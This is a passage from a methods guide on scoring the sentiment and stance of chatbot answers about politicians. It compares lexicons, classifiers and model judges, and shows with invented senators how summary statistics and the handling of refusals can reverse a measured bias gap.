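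The weighting also lets a few strong words outweigh many mild ones. A text with one word at −0.8 and four at +0.2 has a plain average of zero, but its weighted average is (−0.64 + 0.16)/1.6 = −0.30. A reader may well find the text negative too, since one "murderous" is hard to offset with four instances of "decent". The weighting is still a choice, and it should be reported along with the score.

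BOLD doesn't apply this formula to sentiment, for which it uses VADER. It applies it to ratings of eight aspects of emotion:

| Rating | Low end to high end | Original scale | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | unpleasant to pleasant | 1 to 9 | 5 |
| Arousal | calm to excited | 1 to 9 | 5 |
| Dominance | weak to powerful | 1 to 9 | 5 |
| Joy, anger, sadness, fear, disgust (one rating each) | none to strong | 1 to 5 | 1 |

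Psychologists collected ratings for a limited vocabulary, and Dhamala and colleagues used a neural network to predict the ratings of other words. They left out pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions, then rescaled the first three ratings to run from −1 to +1 and the other five from 0 to 1. On the valence scale, for example, the rating for "betray" changes from 1.68 to −0.83, and the rating for "delight" from 8.26 to +0.82. Newer lists leave fewer ratings to predict. *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*, a catalogue of such lists, includes one from 2025 with valence, arousal and dominance scores for about 55,000 terms.

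For the five ratings that can't be negative, the formula becomes Σw²/Σw, which is never lower than the plain average. If one word in a text scores 0.8 for fear and four score 0.1, the plain average is 0.24 and the weighted average is 0.57, so a single frightening word can make a whole answer count as fearful.

The emotion ratings can show which emotions are behind a difference in sentiment. An answer that makes a group sound frightening and one that makes it sound sad could both score −0.4 on sentiment but leave readers with very different impressions. When GPT-2 continued BOLD's prompts about Christianity and Islam, joy was 5.2 percentage points more common in the texts about Christianity, while fear was 2.7 points and disgust 2.2 points more common in those about Islam.

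### Trained classifiers

To build a trained classifier, developers show a neural network thousands of texts that people have labelled, and adjust it until its labels match the human ones. The classifier has no list of words or rules, but it can learn from examples that "not bad" is faint praise.

What a classifier learns depends on the texts it was trained on. One of the classifiers that Huang and colleagues used was trained on film reviews, where "horrible" is nearly always a criticism of the film, but in an answer about asylum camps it may be a plain description. Sheng's group trained their regard classifier on GPT-2's sentences about a few groups defined by gender, race and sexual orientation, so Dhamala and colleagues used it only for BOLD's gender and race prompts and not for religions or ideologies. They also suspected that their toxicity classifier found so little toxicity partly because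 it was trained on social media comments, which don't resemble BOLD's texts.

*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) first used a ready-made classifier to detect the stance of language models' answers to political questions, but the classifier did poorly on a hand-labelled test set. The researchers then labelled 1,320 answers themselves (about 1.5% of the data), four from each combination of prompt and model, and trained the classifier further on those.

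A classifier's output is usually a probability. Inside a simple two-label classifier, the network computes a number z for the text and converts it with

P(positive) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

Training pushes P towards 1 for texts that people labelled positive and towards 0 for the others. If the classifier is well calibrated, people would label about 80% of the texts that it scores at 0.8 as positive. So P describes how likely a text is to be labelled positive, rather than how positive it is.

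A classifier's probability that a sentence is positive does not measure how warm the sentence is. Nearly everyone would label the invented sentence "The law did some good" as positive, so a good classifier might give it 0.99. Another invented sentence, "Hale's law is a miracle, or so she tells us", has much stronger praise, but some readers would hear sarcasm, so the classifier might give it 0.6. If these probabilities were read as degrees of warmth, "some good" would be warmer than "a miracle". In a comparison of two senators, faint praise for one and lavish praise for the other could both average 0.99 and show no gap.

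A probability near 0.5 is just as hard to interpret. The text could be neutral, evenly mixed, ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. A classifier with a separate neutral label helps with the first case. If it gave the asylum answer probabilities of 0.30 for positive, 0.25 for neutral and 0.45 for negative, the tester could report 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, but this difference between probabilities still doesn't measure how negative the answer is. To measure that, the developers have to train the network to predict graded ratings, such as those on the −4 to +4 scale that Hutto and Gilbert's raters used.

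Long answers can also cause trouble. Many classifiers built on BERT, an early Google language model, accept at most 512 tokens, and some software cuts off the rest without warning. If a model tends to put its criticism in the last paragraph, the score may not reflect it.

### Scorers directed at a target

The scorers so far take only a text as input, so they would give the asylum answer the same score whether the tester wanted to measure its tone toward Hale or toward the courts. A target-directed scorer also takes the target as input.

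The answer is negative towards the old camps and the courts, and positive towards the new shelters and the law. Its sentiment towards Hale depends on whether saying she wrote a law that replaced horrible camps counts as praise, which the scorer's designer has to decide.

The narrowest way to score an answer is to look only at the words next to a name. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) placed a blank before the names of 250,000 politicians, had six early models fill it in, and checked the resulting adjectives and verbs against sentiment lists in seven languages. The words for male politicians were more negative than those for female politicians in English, but less negative in most of the other languages. This method rarely attributes words to the wrong person, but it can't detect an evaluation that takes a whole sentence to express.

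A broader version labels the sentiment towards the target in a whole sentence or answer. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, collected language models' comments on 290 public figures and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each comment −1, 0 or +1 for its sentiment towards the figure. This measures the right quality, but three labels are very few for a whole answer. Guarded approval and adulation both get +1, and an answer that praises a senator's early career and condemns her later one may get a 0, the same score as a neutral list of dates.

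A scorer that recognizes the target may be biased for or against it. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put 1,319 politicians' names into the same 450 sentences and found that the seven models they tested gave different sentiment labels depending on the name. Replacing the real names with plausible fictional ones partly solved this. A tester can do the same before scoring, so that every answer is about, say, "Senator Marsh". The scorer then still has a target to rate, which it would not have if the name were deleted.

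### Model judges

A model judge is a target-directed scorer that takes its instructions in ordinary language. The tester writes a rubric, which tells the judge what to rate and what each point on the scale means. As Burnham's tests of the word "sentiment" suggest, the rubric should name the exact quality. One for the asylum answer might read:

> Rate how the answer portrays Senator Marsh. Ignore how good or bad the events are. Count credit for an achievement as praise, even if the wording is plain. −2: condemns her. −1: more criticism than praise. 0: no evaluation, or equal praise and criticism. +1: more praise than criticism. +2: praises her with little or no reservation.

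A judge that followed this rubric should give the answer +1, which becomes +0.5 when rescaled to run from −1 to +1. The opinion-word count gave the same answer −0.5. Both scores are correct, because the rubric measures how the answer portrays the senator and the count measures how many of its opinion words are positive.

Small changes to a rubric can change the scores, and so can an update to the judge. For the result to be repeatable, the tester has to fix and record the judge's version and settings, like those of the model being tested, along with:

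- the full prompt, including the rubric and any examples
- the number of ratings per answer
- the output format, and what happens to replies that don't fit it
- how much text the judge sees at once, and whether it sees real names

If the software always picks the most probable token, a fixed model should give the same label every time. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) used this setting to label news articles, and notes that the variation it reports is therefore only between articles. This setting makes the result repeatable but can hide uncertainty, because a judge that gives 0 and +1 nearly equal probability will return the same label on every run. If the model's provider doesn't allow a low temperature, the tester can collect several ratings and report their average and spread.

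Scoring several answers in one request can produce many unusable replies. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) had nine models label political texts in 34 tasks, including stance and tone. When each request contained one text, only 95 of 147,825 replies were unusable. With ten texts per request, most combinations of model and task still worked well, but Gemma 4 26B gave unusable replies for 72% of the texts in one task, and GPT-5.5 did so for 68% in another. A tester who drops such replies may lose more answers about one senator than about the other.

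The zero point of a scale should be tested separately. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored political leaning by averaging the ratings of three judges, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To test the judges, the researchers wrote one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced answer. On a scale where positive means left, these scored +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5. The judges separated the three easily but rated the balanced answer left of zero. With only one answer of each kind, it is hard to tell whether the judges were off or the balanced answer really leaned left. Either way, a tester who took zero as neutral on that scale would have called the balanced answer biased.

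### Judges compared with classifiers on political text

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly favour further training when someone has labelled enough examples. They usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of the texts given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of the texts deserving a label that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, GPT-4o mini reached a macro-F1 of 50.1 out of 100 when it labelled the ideology of news articles from instructions alone. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B reached 54.6. After further training on labelled articles, GPT-4o mini reached 72.5.

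Hilbig tested newer models, and the four strongest had similar mean F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1: Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.668, GPT-5.5 had 0.660, Gemma 4 31B, which runs on a laptop, had 0.648, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 0.647. GPT-5.5 scored highest on 13 of the 34 tasks, and seven other models each scored highest on at least two. On the simplest tasks, with very few labels and short instructions, the best laptop model and the best commercial model were practically tied, at 0.735 and 0.740. This helps repeatability, because a tester can keep a copy of a downloaded model, while a company may change or withdraw its own.

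Hilbig recommends labelling 100 to 300 texts from the actual task by hand and trying several models on them. He tested only models that work from instructions, but suggests that trained classifiers may be cheaper and more reliable for large datasets with fixed labels. That seems right for an audit that repeats the same questions every week, but for a one-off test of 500 answers, labelling enough text to train a classifier could take longer than labelling the answers themselves.

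Models used as judges may miss praise more often when the subject is political. *Navigating the digital spectrum* had models label the sentiment towards 30 topics. On the political topics, several larger models missed many positive cases, though they were usually right when they chose "positive". A judge like this would understate praise for everyone, and it could label the sentiment towards two politicians as neutral even when the tested model praises them to different degrees. Giving the models a strong political persona also made their labels less accurate, so a judge should not have such a persona.

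None of these studies compared current judges with specially trained classifiers on the tone of chatbot answers, so choosing between them still requires a trial on the tester's own data.

### Whole answers, sentences or mentions

The tester also has to decide how much text gets one score. VADER gives the asylum answer four different scores, depending on the unit:

| Unit | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
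| Whole answer | all four sentences at once | −0.10 |
| Each sentence, then the average | (−0.54 + 0 − 0.44 + 0.43)/4 | −0.14 |
| Only sentences that name Hale | the second sentence | 0 |
| Only sentences about Hale or her law | (0 + 0.43)/2 | +0.22 |

Scoring by sentence limits the drift in long answers and keeps a "but" from affecting the next paragraph. With the extra complaint about the food, the sentence average falls to −0.22, as it should, whereas the whole-answer score jumped to +0.53. However, every sentence counts equally, so adding a neutral one, such as "The law took effect in 2023," moves the original average from −0.14 to −0.11. A model that adds more background about one senator will therefore seem more neutral about her.

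Keeping only the sentences that name the target removes much of the grimness of the subject, as testers often want. But writers don't repeat a name in every sentence. A search for "Hale" misses the fourth sentence, which gives the verdict on her law without naming her. It would also miss sentences that refer to her only as "she" or "the senator". Software that links such expressions to the person they refer to can recover these sentences, with some errors.

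Even the right sentences can lose their meaning when read in isolation. "Senator Hale wrote the law that replaced them" sounds neutral unless the reader knows that "them" refers to horrible camps. A model judge can handle this if it is given the whole answer and rates one sentence at a time, though that takes more requests. For short answers, a single rating of the whole text's sentiment towards the named target is usually enough.

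### Which scorer for which question

| Question | Suitable scorer | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Is the wording positive or negative overall? | VADER | Sentences, then the average |
| What share of the opinion words is positive? | p/(p + n) | Whole answer |
| Does the answer sound fearful, angry or sad? | Weighted average of emotion ratings | Whole answer |
| How does the answer portray this politician? | Target-directed classifier or model judge, with a fictional name | Whole answer, with the target stated |
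| Is the answer for or against this policy? | Classifier or judge instructed to rate stance | Whole answer, with the policy stated |
| Has the tone changed since last month? | A classifier or downloaded judge that stays the same | The same unit every time |

Most claims of political bias concern how a model portrays a politician or policy, so testing them requires a scorer that takes the target into account. VADER and the word count are still useful as a check, since anyone can trace their scores to individual words. If a judge's scores show a large gap between two senators and VADER's show none, the tester should read the answers. The judge may have detected praise in plain wording, as in the sentence about Hale's law, or it may have responded to something other than the text.

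## Combining positive and negative scores with how often they occur

Once every answer has a score, the tester still has to reduce the scores for each politician to something comparable. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts about Senator Hale and the 100 matching prompts about Senator Reyes, with these invented scores:

| | Hale | Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive answers | 30 at +0.4 | 20 at +0.8 |
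| Neutral answers | 60 at 0 | 70 at 0 |
| Negative answers | 10 at −0.8 | 10 at −0.4 |

The model praises Hale more often than Reyes, but more mildly. Its few criticisms of her are harsh, while its criticisms of him are gentle.

Net sentiment, the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones, is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 for Hale and 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 for Reyes, so the model's answers are more favorable to Hale by this measure. The mean score is 0.04 for Hale and 0.12 for Reyes, so by that measure the answers are more favorable to Reyes. Both calculations are correct, so a tester who publishes only one can report a gap in either direction from the same 200 answers.

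### Frequency and intensity in the mean

Write P for the number of positive answers, N for the number of negative ones and T for the number of all scored answers. Let a be the average score of the positive answers, and b the average score of the negative ones without its minus sign. Both are intensities, or distances from zero. The positive answers add P × a to the total of the scores, the negative ones subtract N × b, and the neutral ones add nothing. Dividing by T gives

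mean score = (P/T) × a − (N/T) × b.

For Hale this is 0.30 × 0.4 − 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, and for Reyes it is 0.20 × 0.8 − 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Net sentiment uses the same formula with both intensities set to 1, so it equals the mean when a scorer gives only the labels −1, 0 and +1, as Rozado's did.

The formula is exact only when the neutral answers' scores average zero. Scores inside the neutral band usually average slightly above or below zero, so the tester has to add the share of neutral answers times their average score as a third term.

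Chen (2025), in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, used this formula on six models' answers to 300 geopolitical prompts, and published the positive and negative parts as well as the result:

| Model | Positive part | Negative part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.257 | 0.022 | +0.236 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.079 | 0.039 | +0.040 |
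| OpenAI o1 | 0.023 | 0.094 | −0.072 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.018 | 0.095 | −0.077 |
| DeepSeek Distilled Llama 8B | 0.049 | 0.143 | −0.094 |
| Claude Opus | 0.034 | 0.206 | −0.172 |

The separate positive and negative parts let readers check the combined score. Chen prints Claude Sonnet's score as +0.0769, but 0.0181 − 0.0951 is −0.077, so the sign is wrong, and a reader who saw only the combined score would have thought the model mildly positive. However, each part still mixes frequency with intensity. DeepSeek-R1's 0.257 could come from 26% of its answers at full strength or from 51% at half strength.

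Listing frequencies and intensities separately lets a tester work out how much each contributes to a gap between two means. The frequency part is the difference in frequency times the average of the two intensities, and the intensity part is the difference in intensity times the average of the two frequencies. For the positive answers, Hale's higher frequency contributes (0.30 − 0.20) × 0.6 = +0.06 and her lower intensity contributes (0.4 − 0.8) × 0.25 = −0.10. The senators get negative answers equally often, but Hale's are harsher, which contributes another −0.4 × 0.10 = −0.04. In total, frequency contributes +0.06 and intensity −0.14, which add up to the gap of −0.08.

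Using a mean also assumes that one answer at −0.8 is as bad as two at −0.4. Whether that's true depends on the scale's spacing, which is often arbitrary. VADER's last step, for instance, compresses a sum of word ratings into a score between −1 and 1. A score of 0.4 comes from a sum of 1.69, and a score of 0.8 from a sum of 5.16, about three times as much. If the tester averages these sums instead of the final scores, Hale gets −0.01 and Reyes +0.86, so Hale's result changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. Net sentiment stays the same because the compression never changes a score's sign.

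Probabilities from a trained classifier are even less suitable for averaging, since they aren't degrees of warmth in the first place.

Some indices use the mean absolute score, which ignores the signs:

mean absolute score = (P/T) × a + (N/T) × b.

Adding the sizes of the positive and negative scores, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 for Hale and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 for Reyes. This sum measures how emotional the answers are. It can't detect favouritism, because swapping every compliment for an equally strong insult would leave it unchanged.

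### The label threshold

To count positive and negative answers, the tester has to choose a label threshold, and VADER's documentation gives two typical values. The PyPI page lists ±0.05, while *About the Scoring* lists ±0.5 in almost the same wording. One is presumably a typing error.

The difference between the two thresholds is large. "The book was good", one of PyPI's examples, scores 0.44, which counts as positive under the lower threshold but neutral under the higher one. A text reaches 0.5 only if its ratings add up to at least √5, or about 2.24, so a single "great" (3.1) is enough but a single "good" (1.9) is not.

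For the two senators, raising the threshold reverses the result:

| Threshold | Net sentiment, Hale | Net sentiment, Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.5, Hale's thirty mild compliments count as neutral and her ten harsh criticisms remain. Reyes keeps all his praise and loses his criticism.

The mean score equals net sentiment averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In this table, thresholds up to 0.4 give the first row, those above 0.4 and up to 0.8 give the second, and higher ones give the third. The average is therefore 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04 for Hale and 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12 for Reyes, which are their mean scores. The same holds for any set of scores between −1 and +1. Using the mean is therefore still a choice about thresholds, because it gives them all equal weight, including very high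 ones that only strongly worded text such as a rant or a eulogy would reach.

Dhamala and colleagues sensibly chose ±0.5 for BOLD after scoring texts whose sentiment they already knew. At that threshold, 76.72% of the texts in the gender domain were neutral. But BOLD's texts are short, and VADER's scores drift away from zero in long texts, so the same threshold could leave few neutral answers among 400-word chatbot replies. A tester should set the threshold on answers like the ones in the test, before looking at the gap. Plotting net sentiment against the threshold lets readers check whether a different threshold would have changed the winner.

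### Positive and negative shares can move separately

A gap in net sentiment can come from more praise, less criticism, or both. In BOLD's gender domain, where the prompts are about male and female actors, 17.0% of the texts about men and 17.8% of those about women were positive, a difference that chance could easily produce. The negative shares were 6.9% for men and 4.7% for women, a statistically significant difference. Net sentiment was therefore 0.10 for men and 0.13 for women, with about three quarters of the gap due to the negative texts. These results support the claim that the models criticize women less, but not that they praise women more.

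Two models can also have the same net sentiment and write very differently. In the same study, CTRL, an early model that Dhamala and colleagues set to write in the style of Reddit posts, produced more positive and more negative texts than BERT. Subtracting the negative share from the positive share would hide much of that difference. Every model wrote a larger share of negative texts about fascism than about any other ideology, but some models wrote a smaller share of positive texts about another ideology than about fascism. A tester who looked only at the negative share would have missed the positive texts about fascism.

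It is therefore risky to publish only the positive or only the negative share. *Media Bias and Factors Affecting the Impartiality of News Agencies during COVID-19* measured the attitude of 13 news organizations toward a country by their share of positive articles, on the grounds that this reflects their tendency better than average sentiment does. The share is easy to understand, and a few extreme articles can't distort it. But Hale's positive share is 0.30 whether the other 70 answers are neutral or hostile.

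### Leaving out the neutral answers

Political scientists faced the same problem when they estimated parties' positions from election manifestos. The Comparative Manifesto Project, which has coded more than 3,000 of them, sorts each sentence into a policy category and subtracts the share of left-wing sentences from the share of right-wing ones. This is net sentiment with "right" and "left" in place of "positive" and "negative".

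Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, objected that sentences that are neither left-wing nor right-wing pull a party's score towards the centre. A 200-sentence manifesto with 100 right-wing sentences and no left-wing ones scores 50 on the project's percentage scale. If the party adds 50 sentences of neither kind, the score drops to 40, as if the party had moved to the left.

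One remedy is to divide by the number of positive and negative answers only:

relative balance = (P − N)/(P + N).

Hale gets 20/40 = 0.50 and Reyes gets 10/30 = 0.33. Neutral answers no longer affect the score, and it is easy to interpret, since 0.50 means three compliments for every criticism. But the score is +1 whenever there are no negative answers and −1 whenever there are no positive ones, however few answers there are of the other kind. A senator with one compliment and 99 neutral answers gets +1. At the threshold of 0.5, Hale has no positive answers left and Reyes has no negative ones, so Hale gets −1 and Reyes gets +1.

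Lowe and colleagues prefer the logarithm of the ratio, with 0.5 added to both counts to avoid dividing by zero:

log ratio = ln((P + 0.5)/(N + 0.5)).

For Hale this is ln(30.5/10.5) = 1.07, and for Reyes ln(20.5/10.5) = 0.67. A value of zero means equal numbers of positive and negative answers, and there is no upper or lower limit. They argue that a measure based on ratios reflects what a reader would notice. If a manifesto has 50 sentences for European integration and 20 against, one more against lowers the ratio by about 5%, and a reader would barely notice it. If it has 10 for and 4 against, a fifth sentence against lowers the ratio by 20% and is more noticeable.

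Neither argument clearly applies to chatbots. A voter may read a whole manifesto, but only the tester reads all 100 answers about Hale, and someone who asks once will see one answer. The neutral sentences in a manifesto are also mostly about something else, whereas a neutral answer about Hale shows that the model can discuss her without praise or blame. If it does so 99 times out of 100, that seems more important than the tone of the remaining answer.

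The log ratio also needs a reasonable number of non-neutral answers. One positive answer and no negative ones give ln(1.5/0.5) = 1.10, which is mostly due to the added 0.5 but is slightly higher than Hale's 1.07, based on forty non-neutral answers. Lowe and colleagues also warn that zero on their scale is not automatically the political centre. Similarly, equal praise and criticism are not necessarily the right balance for a politician.

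### The coefficient of imbalance

Janis and Fadner (1943), in *A Coefficient of Imbalance for Content Analysis*, proposed a summary that keeps the neutral material. They worked in the Special War Policies Unit of the US Department of Justice, at a time when researchers were counting the themes of wartime propaganda. They sorted content into favourable (f), unfavourable (u), neutral and non-relevant. With r for all the relevant content and t for all content, relevant or not, the coefficient is

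(f² − fu)/(rt) if f is larger than u, and (fu − u²)/(rt) if u is larger.

If every answer is relevant, r and t are both 100. Hale's coefficient is (900 − 300)/10,000 = 0.06, and Reyes's is (400 − 200)/10,000 = 0.02.

When favourable content is in the majority, the formula factors into (f − u)/r × f/t, which is net sentiment times the share of favourable content. Hale's coefficient of 0.06 is 0.20 × 0.30, and Reyes's 0.02 is 0.10 × 0.20. Praise therefore raises the coefficient both by outnumbering criticism and by being common, which is why Hale's coefficient is three times Reyes's although her net sentiment is only twice his.

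The multiplication makes most values of the coefficient small and hard to interpret. If the model gave Hale half as many compliments and criticisms, her net sentiment would fall by half, to 0.10, and her coefficient by three quarters, to 0.015. Like net sentiment, the coefficient ignores intensity, but it has the advantage of a separate category for non-relevant content, where a tester can put refusals.

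Media researchers still use it. Valič, Rončević and Tomšič (2023), in *How media pluralism navigates ideological orientations*, applied it to 1,434 texts that ten Slovenian news sites published between March and September 2020. They found that most of the sites were significantly more unfavourable to the centre-right government than to the centre-left opposition.

The summaries so far, at a threshold of 0.05:

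| Summary | Hale | Reyes | What raises it | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.04 | 0.12 | Frequent or strong praise | A few extreme answers can outweigh many mild ones |
| Net sentiment | 0.20 | 0.10 | Frequent praise, rare criticism | Faint praise counts as much as adulation |
| Mean absolute score | 0.20 | 0.20 | Any strong feeling | Praise and insults look the same |
| Relative balance | 0.50 | 0.33 | Praise outnumbering criticism | One non-neutral answer can give ±1 |
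| Log ratio | 1.07 | 0.67 | Praise outnumbering criticism | Unreliable when few answers are non-neutral |
| Coefficient of imbalance | 0.06 | 0.02 | Praise that is common and outnumbers criticism | Halving praise and criticism cuts it to a quarter |

Five of the six figures differ between the senators, and four of those five favour Hale. All four count answers and ignore their intensity, so they don't outweigh the fifth by four to one.

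### What refusals do to the figures

Suppose 20 of Reyes's 70 neutral answers are refusals. Testers often drop refusals from the data, which leaves 80 answers with the same total score of 12. The mean rises from 12/100 = 0.12 to 12/80 = 0.15, even though the answers about Reyes are no more positive. In general, if a share R of the answers are refusals that scored zero, dropping them divides the mean and net sentiment by 1 − R. The relative balance and the log ratio don't change because they exclude neutral answers.

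Counting refusals as zero has its own problem, because a scorer may not rate them as zero. In Chen's data, Claude Opus had a cluster of sentiment scores between about −0.5 and −0.8, which he attributes mainly to cautious replies and refusals when the model lacked information. If Reyes's 20 refusals scored −0.6 each, they would cancel out all the rest:

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Reyes's mean | Reyes's net sentiment |
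|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Drop them | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Keep the scorer's −0.6 for each | 0.00 | −0.10 |

None of these rows shows what the model would have written if it had answered. Twenty mild criticisms at −0.4 would have lowered Reyes's mean to 0.04, the same as Hale's, and twenty warm compliments at +0.8 would have raised it to 0.28. A tester can publish this range when refusals are common. If the tester counts refusals as non-relevant in the coefficient of imbalance, r falls to 80 and t stays at 100, so the coefficient rises only from 0.02 to 0.025. If the tester drops the refusals completely, it rises to 0.031.

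The effect can be much larger in real data than in this example. DeepSeek Chat answered only 38 of Chen's 300 prompts, and he excluded the canned refusals from its sentiment figures. He describes the model's mean of +0.04 as neutral in tone, but that mean covers only the 13% of prompts the model answered. Counting each refusal as zero would give +0.005. Either way, the important finding is that the model usually refused.

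### Composite indices

Some researchers go further and combine sentiment with other qualities in a single bias score. Chen computes one for each answer:

bias = 0.45 × partisanship + 0.25 × (1 − topicality) + 0.25 × |sentiment| + 0.05 × (1 − objectivity).

Separate trained networks produce the four scores. Partisanship is the answer's distance from the centre of a political map with a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis, divided by √2 so that it can't exceed 1. Topicality is how closely the answer matches the meaning of the prompt, and objectivity is how impartial its language is.

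Chen set the weights by perceived importance and acknowledges that this is subjective. The weights determine how much of one kind of fault counts as equal to a given amount of another. For example, an answer that is on topic, objective and politically balanced, but as positive as the scale allows, gets 0.25. A completely unemotional answer that the classifier rates as 89% liberal and 11% conservative, with no lean on the other axis, gets the same score. Nothing in the data shows that these two answers are equally biased, and most people worried about political bias would probably object only to the second.

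Taking the absolute value of a sentiment score removes its direction. Adding the positive and negative parts from Chen's table gives a mean absolute score of 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.24 for Claude Opus, so sentiment adds about 0.07 to DeepSeek-R1's bias score and 0.06 to Claude Opus's. Although these amounts are similar, DeepSeek-R1's scores came largely from stock nationalistic replies to questions about China, while Claude Opus's came largely from caution.

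The sentiment term changes the ranking. Claude Opus has a higher bias score than o1, 0.238 against 0.225, but without the sentiment term it has a lower one, about 0.178 against 0.196. Claude Opus ranks as more biased because a classifier rated the tone in which it declined to speculate as negative.

Chen gave topicality a weight of 25% to account for canned refusals and set replies, but oddly left the canned refusals out of the composite. DeepSeek Chat's average topicality over all prompts is 0.137, by far the lowest of the six models. Using that figure in the formula would raise its bias score from 0.262 to about 0.41, making it the most biased model in the study, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 0.359.

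#### The entropy-weighted bias score

In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) wanted to distinguish models that lean consistently from models that give a different answer each time. They asked 43 models multiple-choice survey questions, ten times each, and for the most divisive topics coded every answer as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. Their score therefore measures partisanship, not tone, but a tester could apply the same formula to positive, negative and neutral answers.

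It starts from the directional score D, the share of pro-Democratic answers minus the share of pro-Republican ones. It then applies a penalty based on entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread over the three categories:

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log₂ p<sub>i</sub>

weighted score = D × (1 − H/log₂ 3).

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers in category i. H is zero when all answers fall into one category, and log₂ 3, about 1.58, when they are split equally among the three categories. Peng and colleagues print the entropy formula without its minus sign, but the range they give for H shows that they intended one.

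The weighted score is 0.037 for Senator Hale and 0.027 for Senator Reyes. Hale's net sentiment is twice Reyes's, but the answers about her are more spread out, which removes most of her lead.

Entropy doesn't depend on which categories the answers fall into. Suppose one model gives the Democratic answer half the time and a neutral answer the other half. A second gives the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican answer 25% of the time. D is 0.5 for both. The first model gets a weighted score of 0.18 and the second gets 0.24, so the second counts as more consistently partisan, even though it sometimes gives the Republican answer and the first never does. A penalty that depended on the distance between answers would avoid this.

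A weighted score near zero can also be ambiguous. Peng and colleagues note that it can mean neutrality or inconsistency, and a user would experience these very differently. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 1.00, which requires every coded answer to favour the Democrats. But Peng and colleagues coded failures to answer as missing, and the closed commercial models responded on average only 45% of the time, so a score of 1.00 may partly reflect which questions a model answered.

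#### LLMBI

Oketunji, Anas and Saina (2023), in *Large Language Model (LLM) Bias Index*, proposed an index with a more ambitious formula:

LLMBI = Σ w<sub>i</sub>B<sub>i</sub> + P(D) + λS.

B<sub>i</sub> is the bias score for dimension i, such as gender, race or religion, and w<sub>i</sub> is its weight. P(D) is a penalty for training data that lacks diversity, S is a score for sentiment bias, and λ determines how much S counts.

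The published code is much simpler than the formula suggests. It uses TextBlob, a Python library, to score the sentiment of an answer between −1 and +1, and takes the absolute value. That one number serves as the only bias score, with a weight of 1, and also as S, with λ = 1.5. The diversity penalty is 0.2 for every answer. The whole index is therefore

LLMBI = 0.2 + 2.5 × |sentiment|.

The index does not measure gender, race or religion separately. The prompt's topic supplies the label, so if the question is about women, the index counts any strong sentiment in the answer as gender bias. The constant 0.2 can't affect any comparison, although it makes the index look as if it includes something about training data.

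The highest of the 18 scores that Oketunji and colleagues report for GPT-4 is 0.8875, for an answer about the role of women in technology. They say this could indicate extremely positive or extremely negative sentiment. The score implies a sentiment value 0.275 from zero, which is not extreme, and the published answer is admiring, with praise for pioneers such as Ada Lovelace and Grace Hopper. An answer on the principles of Buddhism has the third-highest score, 0.8192. It lists the Noble Eightfold Path, so it contains the word "right" eight times, and a sentiment dictionary may well have scored each one as positive. The lowest score, 0.2738, is for an answer on how poverty affects education, which Oketunji and colleagues interpret as more neutral and less biased.

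Senators Hale and Reyes would both average 0.2 + 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.70, so this index can't be used to test for favouritism.

Combining measures makes the most sense when they mostly agree. In the tests by Akyürek and colleagues, sentiment, regard and toxicity often disagreed, and an average of the three would have hidden that. A composite could still be useful for picking out the most suspicious answers for a person to read, since poorly chosen weights would then waste some time but wouldn't produce a false finding.

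### The figures to publish

Six numbers per politician are enough to recalculate all the single-group summaries above, provided that the neutral answers average close to zero. With 20 of Reyes's neutral answers treated as refusals, they are:

| | Hale | Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals | 0 | 20 |
| Positive answers | 30 | 20 |
| Negative answers | 10 | 10 |
| Average score of the positive answers | +0.4 | +0.8 |
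| Average score of the negative answers | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Subtraction gives 60 neutral answers for Hale and 50 for Reyes. Readers can count refusals as zero if they prefer, and those who care only about harsh criticism can read just the last row.

The tester also has to state the label threshold. If it is low, such as 0.05, the neutral answers shift the mean by less than 0.05, which may be small enough to ignore. If it is 0.5, they could shift the mean a lot, so the table needs another row for their average.

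Six numbers can't show how the scores vary within each category. Thirty answers at +0.4 look the same in the table as fifteen at +0.1 and fifteen at +0.7, but a threshold of 0.5 would remove all of the first set and only half of the second. A histogram of each politician's scores would show this variation. So would a file with every score, which readers could also use to calculate the distances between distributions and the error bars needed for a comparison.

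## Comparing groups and stating the uncertainty

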